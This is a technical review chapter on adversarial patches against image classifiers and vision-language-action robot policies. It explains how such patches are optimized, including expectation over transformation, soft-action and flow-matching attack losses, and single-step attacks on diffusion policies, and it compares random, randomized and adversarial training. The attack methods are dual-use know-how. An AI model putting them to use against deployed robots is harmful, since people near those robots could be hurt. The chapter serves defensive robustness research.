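Like the sticker of Brown and colleagues, a printed patch has to work on average over many views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the general method expectation over transformation. In the notation used here, the search becomes:

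$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x,\delta), y)\big]$$

Each transformation t is one way the patch might appear in the image, and T is the distribution of these transformations. At every gradient step, the optimizer draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results.

This requires a gradient through the transformation. For a rendered 3D object, Athalye and colleagues noted that once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of the texture's pixels plus a constant, so the renderer only has to supply the weights and constants. They used this method to print a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in 2. The classifier had recognized an ordinary printed turtle every time.

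The range of transformations matters, as it does in domain randomization. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 30 degrees in either direction, scaled them by up to 10%, and slightly varied perspective and lighting. A wider range makes the attack harder because one pattern must work in more situations, and Athalye and colleagues found that this usually takes a larger perturbation. A patch optimized across all views can't do more damage on average than separate patches tuned to each view, but it is more relevant for training because the visitor can slide only one sheet under the mug.

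### From wrong labels to wrong movements

A robot's action can be wrong by a millimetre or by the width of the table, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The inner search therefore needs a loss that reflects the size of the error, and the right loss depends on how the policy produces actions.

OpenVLA, a widely used VLA policy, outputs actions as discrete tokens. For each direction of movement or rotation, it picks one of 256 bins, each about 0.007 wide on the robot's action scale. The usual loss for such a choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct bin. Suppose the correct bin is 128, and one perturbation moves 90% of the probability to bin 129 while another moves it to bin 250. Both leave 10% on the correct bin, so the cross-entropy is 2.3 in each case. If the robot executes the most likely bin, the first perturbation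 changes its movement by 0.007 and the second by about 0.85.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss measured in actions. They averaged the values of the action bins, weighted by probability, to get a "soft action", then pushed this average toward whichever end of the range was further from the correct action. The average changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas the most likely bin stays the same until another overtakes it, so the gradient of the most likely bin's value is zero almost everywhere.

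Danskin's theorem applies when the inner search and the weight update use the same loss. If a defender's search maximizes action error while the update lowers cross-entropy, training may still help, but it no longer minimizes the worst case of either loss.

Other policies generate continuous actions. π0 uses flow matching, which starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it into a chunk of actions over several steps. At each step, the network receives the images and the partly refined chunk, and outputs the direction in which to move the chunk. Diffusion policies work similarly, but their networks estimate the noise left in the chunk. In both cases, the gradient from the finished action to the image has to pass through every refinement step, and Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) point out in *Diffusion Policy Attacker* that this takes a lot of computation.

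They avoided the long chain by attacking a single step. They took a good action, added a known amount of noise and searched for an image perturbation that made the network misjudge that noise. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, used the equivalent loss for flow matching in training. If A is the demonstrated chunk, z is random noise, and A<sup>τ</sup> = τA + (1 − τ)z is a mixture of the two, the inner search over images is roughly

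$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau,z}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^{\tau}, x+\delta) - (A-z)\big\|^2$$

where v<sub>θ</sub> is the direction that the network outputs and A − z is the correct one. This is the loss that π0 minimizes in ordinary training, so the min-max formula applies unchanged. The gradient is short but noisy, because it depends on the draws of τ and z. Guo and colleagues added the ordinary loss on undisturbed images with equal weight. They also checked that the substitute measures something useful. In a pilot study, the flow-matching loss and the success rate had a correlation of −0.95.

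*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a third approach, which trains only the visual encoder and doesn't use actions. An inner search looks for a patch that moves the encoder's output far from its output on the clean image. Each update then moves the output on the patched image back toward what the original encoder produced on the clean one. The researchers kept improving one patch across batches and restarted it from random colours at fixed intervals, so that the encoder wouldn't adapt to a single pattern.

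Because no gradient passes through the part of the policy that generates actions, the same procedure can work for token-based and continuous policies. However, it gives a change in the encoding of the tablecloth the same weight as a change in the encoding of the mug. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the policy attending to the same image regions as the original model when computing actions.

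### Many frames, one task

Each of these losses covers a single frame, but a task takes hundreds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models the attack over a whole episode. The attacker changes only what the policy observes, while the environment still evolves from its true state. The worst attacker minimizes the total reward over the episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training such an attacker and training the policy.

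This takes many trial runs, and VLA developers often have only recorded demonstrations, which provide no gradient from the pixels to eventual success or failure. Guo and colleagues therefore used the error at a single step as a substitute, reasoning that demonstrated actions usually lead to success and that large departures from them usually don't. The substitute is imperfect, since in the experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier, random action errors did far less harm than equally large errors caused by a patch.

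The type of action may also affect how quickly small errors accumulate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple imitation policies can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, but at most polynomially when they are discrete tokens. A low worst-case error per frame is therefore less reassuring for a continuous policy. The paper also shows that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid this exponential growth, which is a reason to use varied data regardless of how one defends against attacks.

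Frame-by-frame training also gives the imagined attacker more freedom than a printed sheet would, because the search can choose a new perturbation for every image. Chen, Xue and Chen measured the difference with pixel-bounded perturbations in a simulated task with a can. One policy's success rate fell from 92% to 10% with a single fixed perturbation on all frames, and to 2% with a new one computed for each frame. Random noise reduced it only to 88%. A policy that withstands the worst perturbation of every frame also withstands any fixed one, but it has to learn to handle a harder problem than a printed sheet presents.

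### How the training fails

A weak inner search trains the model on easy examples, so the training loss is lower than the true worst-case loss. The search that needs the least compute takes one step of size ε from the original image. This would have found the worst corner for the two-pixel detector, because the loss rises in the same direction all the way there. In a network, the loss surface can curve so that a single step reaches a harmless perturbation while worse ones remain nearby.

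Training can even produce such a surface. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls the result "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training data. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training ended at 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for ten-step training. Starting the single step from a random point helps, partly because it makes the average perturbation smaller. With an ε of 16, however, this version reached only 22%, compared with 31% for ten steps. A simple precaution is to run PGD on a few training images now and then and stop training if accuracy collapses.

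Longer searches can also be too weak. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on randomly placed patches, then attacked it with increasing numbers of steps. The error rose only from 16.4% after 10 steps to 18.1% after 100, so stopping there would have made the model look robust. After 1,000 steps, the error was 57.2%.

Sometimes the search takes plenty of steps but follows a useless gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine published defences it examined relied on this effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes: operations with no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of network evaluations that make the gradient vanish or explode.

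All three can occur in robot policies even when nobody has designed a defence. Picking the most likely token has no usable gradient, and diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise and run the network repeatedly. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) argues that the robustness earlier researchers reported for flow-matching policies was largely an illusion, because their attacks ignored the refinement steps. It also finds that gradients from early and late steps partly conflict, so adding them cancels some of the signal. A defender whose inner search adds these gradients trains on weaker patches than a real attacker could make.

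The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is optimized against the defended model and takes its defence into account. Against a randomized defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation. Researchers also look for warning signs, such as a gradient-free attack succeeding where PGD fails. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model's apparent robustness can come from obfuscated gradients even when none of these signs appear.

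Even a perfect search for the worst perturbation covers only the set of perturbations allowed in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations went just beyond that limit. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with patches in one fixed position. Its error was 3.0% when the test patch was in that position and 93.9% when the attacker could move it. It did worse than the model trained on patches of random colours in random positions. A robot trained with optimized patches only in the corner of its view could fail as badly when one appears under the mug.

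Enlarging the set of allowed perturbations exposes the model to more kinds of change. Guo and colleagues included several kinds, such as noise, rotation and different lighting, and let the search choose among them. Their rule favours the kind that has raised the loss most so far, with a bonus for kinds it has seldom tried. However, a larger set is harder for the model to learn. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong search assigned every image to the same class. And if the set allows a patch to cover the mug entirely, the image no longer contains the information the model needs to answer correctly.

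## Why random sampling can miss the worst case

The inner search slows down every training step, so an engineer might instead have a simulator render the mug under millions of random lamps, tablecloths and coloured squares. This can find the worst scenes when a scene varies in only a few ways, but it is unlikely to produce an optimized patch, which consists of thousands of separate colour values.

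### The gap for a linear model

Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of d pixel values. Every weight is +1 or −1, and a perturbation may change each value by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights raises the values with positive weights by ε and lowers the others by ε. Every change then adds ε to the score, for a total shift of εd.

Now let a coin flip decide whether each value goes up or down by ε. Most of the changes cancel, and the average shift is zero. Because the flips are independent, their variances add up to ε²d, so the standard deviation of the shift is ε√d. The ratio of the attacker's shift to a typical random one is

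$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{d}$$

The 50-by-50 colour patch of Liu and colleagues has d = 7,500, which gives a ratio of about 87. With an ε of 8, the attacker shifts the score by 60,000, while about two thirds of random patterns shift it by less than 700. Trying more patterns helps little, since the best of a million would typically shift the score by about 3,400. A single random pattern has less than a one in ten quadrillion chance of shifting the score by even a tenth as much as the attacker does.

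Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the combined effect of many small changes grows with the number of pixels. In the earlier example of a detector with 150,528 equally weighted colour values, an attacker could shift the estimate by 12 cm, but changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by 0.3 mm.

Real robot policies also perform worse under optimized perturbations than under random ones. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success rate in simulation from 76.5% to 71.7%, while the strongest optimized patches lowered it to almost zero.

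A real model's weights differ in size, which narrows the gap somewhat. For any linear model, the ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if the score depends on a single pixel and √d if all weights have the same magnitude. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that the ratio approaches about 0.8√d for a weight vector pointing in a random direction, or 69 for the patch.

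Random textures also differ from coin flips because neighbouring points on a tablecloth tend to have similar colours. Suppose the simulator divides the patch into 100 blocks of 5 by 5 cells and brightens or darkens each block as a whole. If all the weights within a block have the same sign, each block acts like one large pixel, so there are only 100 independent choices and the ratio falls from 87 to 10. If positive and negative weights are mixed at random within the blocks, they largely cancel and the ratio stays near 87. Franceschi and colleagues proved a general version of this for correlated Gaussian noise. Correlation lowers the ratio when the noise varies most along the patterns the model is sensitive to, but for typical weights the ratio is still on the order of √d.

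The flat colours, gradients and checks that Tobin and colleagues used are even more restricted. A flat colour is defined by only three numbers, so sampling these textures will never produce an optimized patch.

### When the model is not linear

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) proved the √d result for linear classifiers under random noise, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to nonlinear ones. Both measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The length of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is the image's distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier's answer switches. A perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long to change the label, because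 nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

They also analysed a case between random noise and a full attack. Pick m random patterns and let the attacker mix them freely, looking for the shortest mixture that changes the label. If r<sub>m</sub> is its length, then with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^{*}\;\le\; r_m\;\le\;1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r^{*}$$

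The factors ζ<sub>1</sub> and ζ<sub>2</sub> don't depend on d. They are close to 1 when m is at least about 250, but much further from 1 for a single random direction, so in that case the theorem gives only a rough range.

The result requires a boundary that curves very little. To define curvature, Fawzi and colleagues considered, at each point on the boundary, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls. For every competing class near the image, κ times the distance to that class's boundary must be at most 0.2m/(ζ<sub>2</sub>d). This condition is severe when m = 1 and the image has thousands of pixels.

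They tested the prediction on four image classifiers, with m ranging from d to d/100. The average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m) r*. They also fooled a network with an invisible perturbation that combined only shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

The formula implies that even a little optimization greatly reduces the change an attacker needs. An attacker who can tune a mixture of 75 random patterns on the 7,500-value patch needs a change about 10 times as large as the smallest one that works, compared with about 87 times for pure noise.

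*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides some evidence against the simplest version of the linear account. It found that networks behave much less linearly in the direction of an adversarial example than in random directions, which contradicts an assumption made by Goodfellow and colleagues. The finding matters less for the theorem for nonlinear classifiers, because that theorem assumes a nearly flat boundary, not a linear response on the way to it.

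Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated the probability of finding an error by chance. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and a tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, then

$$P(\text{error})\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{d/2}$$

For d = 7,500 and a ball five times as wide as necessary, this is less than 10<sup>−66</sup>.

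In experiments on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, researchers used small adversarial perturbations to change a ResNet50 network's answer on 94.2% of images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to ten times as large as the adversarial one. At least one random perturbation caused an error on only 2.5% of these images.

On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same test found errors on 41% of them. If the boundary were flat, the chance of finding an error would be only about one in 5,000 per image, so the formula greatly underestimated random testing there. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may also have missed the smallest perturbation that causes an error, in which case the random perturbations were larger relative to that minimum than they seemed.

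### Scenes that never come up

The same problem can be put in terms of scenes. If a share p of all scenes makes the robot fail, the probability that N independent draws miss every one of them is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If one in a million scenes causes a failure, a random sample of 100,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Engineers would need to sample about three million scenes for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

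The formula applies to testing as well as training. *ROBOGATE* (2026) notes that domain randomization improves a policy during training but does not systematically test it across the range of scenes. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran such a test in simulation on a commercial truck's planning software. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. None of the 2,000 random episodes ended in a collision, while a simple academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of its random tests.

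After training on 1,000 episodes each, two search methods caused collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of 300 further episodes. Both methods look for harmful errors, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary driving fails, and the first method settled on much less likely errors than the second. Even without these results, the 2,000 collision-free episodes were weak evidence of safety. If one episode in 700 ended in a collision, 2,000 episodes would still include no collisions about 6% of the time.

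Even when a rare failure appears in training, it barely changes the average loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in ordinary scenes and 100 in the one scene in a million that fails. The failing scenes raise the average by only 0.0001. Changing the weights to fix those scenes would still increase the average loss if it raised the loss elsewhere from 0.1 to 0.1002. If training uses 100,000 scenes in batches of 100, a single failing scene affects only one of the 1,000 weight updates, and the other 999 can undo what the model learned from it.

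*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) describes this as a consequence of optimizing average performance. An alternative is to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of only the highest losses, such as the worst 5%. However, estimates of its gradient from small batches are very noisy. Robey and colleagues used CVaR to train models that withstand most perturbations rather than all.

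This gives more weight to the worst samples, but the samples still have to include something harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in linear regression, as the number of inputs grows, the loss in performance from withstanding all but a tiny share of random perturbations shrinks to zero, while the loss from withstanding the worst one does not. This is because most random perturbations have little effect in high dimensions.

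### When random scenes are enough

Domain randomization can cover the worst case when few parameters matter. Three lighting parameters with ten values each make 1,000 combinations, and an engineer can render them all. Random draws work nearly as well, since 10,000 of them have only a 0.005% chance of missing any particular combination. But twenty parameters with ten values each make 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, which would take about three billion years to render at a thousand scenes per second.

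The ten values also have to be close enough together. If glare blinds the camera only when the lamp is within one degree of a certain angle, that range can fall between two of the values.

Finding a failure in a simulator with twenty parameters doesn't always take 10<sup>20</sup> scenes. If the detector fails whenever the lamp is in the lowest tenth of its range, regardless of the other nineteen parameters, then one scene in ten reveals the problem. Failures become hard to find when they require bad values of several parameters at once. The table assumes that the bad values of each of these parameters make up one tenth of its range.

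| Parameters that must be bad together | Share of scenes that fail | Chance that 100,000 random scenes miss every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 20 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | Practically 100% |

A moved lamp, a new tablecloth or a bumped camera stand probably belongs near the top of this table, which would help explain why domain randomization works as well as it does. An optimized patch belongs at the bottom, because thousands of colour values have to fit the model's weights. If a simulator gives every cell of a square a random colour, the possible images include every patch an attacker could print. Patches then meet Jin and colleagues' condition that the randomized images include the real ones, but the simulator will almost never draw a strong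 patch.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that searches guided by an approximate model of the failures can also struggle when scenes have many parameters. Projected gradient descent avoids much of this difficulty because a single gradient gives a useful direction for every pixel.

### What errors under noise reveal

A model may still work on scenes its training missed. It uses the same weights for every scene, so learning from one changes its behaviour in others. This is how detectors trained only in simulation can work on real photographs.

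Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a more specific reason to take random testing seriously. They argued that errors under random noise and adversarial examples come from the same weakness. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

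$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

The networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this relationship. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any label found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the noise test had missed.

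Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) of an error. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the original image.

The linear formula also shows that worst-case robustness improves slowly as errors under noise become rarer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48. If a model makes no errors on 2,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.15%. For a linear model, an error rate below that limit means the nearest error is at least 0.30 away, a small distance compared with the 5.54 by which the noise moved the image. Errors under noise are therefore good evidence that adversarial examples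 exist nearby, but finding no errors is only weak evidence that they don't.

Testing with random noise takes little compute and can still help check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy in noise. Sutton and colleagues described another case in which random tests work. In that case, typical images lie so close to the classifier's boundary that noise often pushes them across it, however many pixels there are, but such a classifier would be too fragile to use.

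If the two kinds of error are linked, training on noise should give some protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, though a smaller one than adversarial training gave. But noise helped little when Goodfellow and colleagues used single gradient steps to attack networks that read handwritten digits. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

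*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 with a stronger test. The table gives accuracy for one network design. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, and noise limits are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Undisturbed images | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
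| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Random noise, highest losses only (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Training on noise made the network better at handling noise but didn't protect it against AutoAttack. The CVaR model classified 33.5% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but this apparent robustness disappeared under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. Adversarial training helped against both noise and adversarial attacks, but it lowered accuracy on undisturbed images by 11 percentage points.

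The zero accuracies don't necessarily contradict the moderate improvement that Ford and colleagues found. Noise training may move the nearest error farther from an input but still within the attack's limit, so accuracy under that attack stays at zero.

These noise results all concern small changes spread across the whole image. A patch makes large changes in one region, often far beyond the distance over which the boundary is nearly flat, so accuracy under Gaussian noise doesn't reliably predict robustness to patches. Random-colour patches are more like adversarial patches than Gaussian noise is, but the theory doesn't establish whether training on them moves the boundary far enough. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, this training helped somewhat on traffic signs but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, so the benefit may depend on the task.

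## Tests of randomized and varied training against optimized patches

The most direct test would be to train a robot policy with domain randomization, optimize a patch against the finished policy, and count how often the robot still completes its task. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a policy that acts on camera images. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* lists domain randomization among the classical defences against adversarial perturbations. However, the evidence on patches comes from image classifiers and from robot policies whose training data happened to be varied, and most of it is discouraging.

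The closest experiment on a robot is in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), where a learned attacker disturbed the walking controller of a four-legged robot. A controller trained with domain randomization survived larger pushes than one trained without it, but the attacker still made the robot fail. Fine-tuning on such attacks worked better, and the fine-tuned controller withstood another round of them on the real robot. This fits the argument about rare scenes, since independent random draws seldom produce a harmful sequence of disturbances. However, a printed patch acts through the camera, so the walking result is only an analogy.

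### Random patches in the training images

The closest thing to a direct test with patches is an experiment by Rao and colleagues, in which training on randomly coloured patches gave small image classifiers almost no protection on CIFAR-10. The attack was adaptive, and its patches were the same size as the training patches and stayed within the same border region, which made this a very fair test of training on random patches.

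The results look very different under a weaker attack. The table shows the error on CIFAR-10 when the attacker optimizes only the colours of a randomly placed patch, with three attempts per image.

| Steps per attempt | No patches in training | Random patches in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% |
| 25 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% |

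When the attacker optimizes a patch for ten steps, training on random patches seems to have nearly halved the error. Most of that benefit is gone after 100 steps, and with 30 attempts of 100 steps each, the error reaches 99.4%. Training on random patches made effective patches take longer to find but did not eliminate them. The delay does little to protect the mug robot, because a visitor needs to compute the patch only once.

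Traffic signs were a partial exception, as random patches also reduced the error there, from 12.5% to 6.7%, when the attacker's patch stayed in one corner. Rao and colleagues suggest that traffic signs may be harder to attack with patches than CIFAR-10 images.

Random occlusion has proved more useful in a defence that also covers parts of the image at test time. *PatchCleanser* (2021) slides masks over the image so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, then compares the classifier's predictions. The classifier must therefore recognize partly hidden objects. Training with Cutout, which blanks out random squares, helps it do so and considerably improved the defence's accuracy. The protection itself comes from the masking and comparison, and the resulting guarantee holds for every patch up to an assumed size, such as 2% of the image, even under adaptive attack.

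Even there, searching for masks to train on worked better than sampling them at random. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) replaced the random squares with the masks that raised the loss most. One version of its search needs 26 runs of the network per image.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trained a patch detector on one patch and tested it on nine others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar patches was 83% with Cutout and 86% with RandAugment, which applies random standard edits to the training images. Adding random noise during training did not improve robustness in this study either. The patches came from a fixed set, so the study did not test adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and could try to evade it.

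### Three numbers instead of thousands

A patch has thousands of colour values, which is one reason random draws miss the harmful ones. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared random and worst-case training on image changes with only three parameters: a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts along two axes of up to about 10% of the image's size. Random training should work best with so few parameters.

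In random training, the network trained on each image under one random rotation and shift at a time. In "worst-of-10" training, the researchers drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image, ran the network on all ten and trained only on the one with the highest loss. They then tested every finished model on a grid of 775 combinations and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The test was adaptive because it searched for each model's own errors, and it covered the same range of rotations and shifts as training.

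| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

Random training nearly solved the problem for digits and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but it gained only 1.5 points on ImageNet. It also lowered accuracy on undisturbed ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%, while worst-of-10 training left it at 76.1%. Widening the random range to rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13% barely helped, with accuracy at 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.9% on ImageNet.

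Rarity alone can't explain the ImageNet result, since random training can sample a three-parameter space well. After random training, the network classified 68.6% of photographs correctly under a random rotation and shift, twice its accuracy on the full grid. Most photographs had only a few bad combinations of rotation and shift. Fixing these hardly changes the average loss, so random training does little to fix them, whereas worst-of-10 training focuses on them.

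Both methods drew from the same random distribution, but worst-of-10 training used the model's performance to choose among samples. It also took about six times as long, and Engstrom and colleagues did not give random training equal computing time, so the comparison slightly favours the worst-case method.

Their results also show that measured accuracy depends heavily on how the attack searches. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random combinations of angle and shift reduced it to 20.1% and the grid search reduced it to 2.8%. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many low peaks as angle and shift vary. For attacks on pixels and patches, gradients usually work far better than sampling. An adaptive test therefore has to use whichever search finds the most errors for the changes the attacker may make.

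*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) extended the idea by penalizing answers that change under the worst transformation. According to its title, this improved ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

### Training on the wrong perturbation set

Using the model to search for changes to train on doesn't help much if the search covers the wrong changes. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested the two leading defences of the time, pixel-bounded adversarial training and randomized smoothing, against stickers on stop signs, patterned eyeglass frames on faces, and patches. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the training images, then takes the most common answer over 1,000 noisy copies of each test image.

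They also proposed training on images with optimized rectangles. To make each one, they slide a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most, fix it there, and optimize its colours with projected gradient descent. For traffic signs, the rectangle covered about 5% of the image.

The table gives results on 40 stop signs after 1,000 attack steps, along with accuracy on unaltered traffic signs of all kinds. The attacks were adaptive and had full access to each model. The stickers were several small rectangles in fixed places, so they differed in shape and placement from the single movable rectangle used in training. Wu and colleagues added all the stickers to the images digitally.

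| Training | Stop signs under attack | All signs, undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 98.7% |
| Pixel-bounded adversarial | 42.5% | 97.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% | 98.2% |
| Optimized rectangles | 90.5% | 92.5% |

Randomized smoothing is the closest of these methods to random variation, and it did better than pixel-bounded training here. But it also uses noise and voting at test time, so the table doesn't show how much the noisy training images helped on their own. The result also didn't hold up on faces, where smoothing's accuracy under the eyeglass attack was below 20%. The best pixel-bounded model's accuracy stayed under 40% against strong eyeglass attacks and dropped about 20 points on undisturbed faces.

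Wu and colleagues varied the size of patch attacks on faces. The training rectangle covered about 10% of the image, and the test patches appeared at random positions.

| Patch size in the test | Ordinary | Pixel-bounded | Smoothing | Optimized rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the image | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 97.2% |
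| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% |

Training on rectangles still protected the model when the patch was 1.5 times the size used in training, but most of the protection was gone at 2.5 times. Against small patches, both older defences did worse than no defence. When the attack could change every pixel, with an ε of 8, the rectangle-trained face models got 0% right, the same as the ordinary model. On traffic signs, rectangle training raised accuracy against the same attack from 24.7% to between 39% and 47%.

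Engstrom and colleagues found a similar mismatch. On CIFAR-10, a network with pixel-bounded adversarial training had 6.0% accuracy on the grid of rotations and shifts. On handwritten digits, this training reduced accuracy on the grid from 26.0% to 1.2%.

Wu and colleagues did not test training on randomly coloured rectangles, so their results alone can't show whether the model benefited from the optimized colours or just from seeing parts of the image covered. Rao and colleagues ran that test a year later and found that the optimized colours accounted for most of the benefit.

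### Patches against policies with varied training data

The experiments on VLA policies have a different gap, because they include strong attacks but no policy trained with domain randomization for this purpose. Wang and colleagues studied OpenVLA, a policy trained on large collections of robot demonstrations, and versions of it fine-tuned on each of LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). *When Robots Obey the Patch* extended the attack to OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which the attacker could not inspect.

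Both papers use two kinds of patch. The "LIBERO patch" was computed with the OpenVLA version fine-tuned on the Long tasks. The "BridgeData patch" was computed with the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a set of 60,096 real demonstrations from 24 environments. The papers call the BridgeData setting "physical", but all the tests in the table were simulated. The figures are success rates averaged over the four groups of tasks, with 500 trials per group for OpenVLA and 100 for the other models. The first row shows the strongest attack by Wang and colleagues, and the other rows come from *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

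| Policy tested | No patch | Random patch | LIBERO patch | BridgeData patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one version per group | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per group | 97.0% | Not reported | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all groups | 98.3% | Not reported | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| π0 | 92.0% | Not reported | 86.0% | 83.5% |

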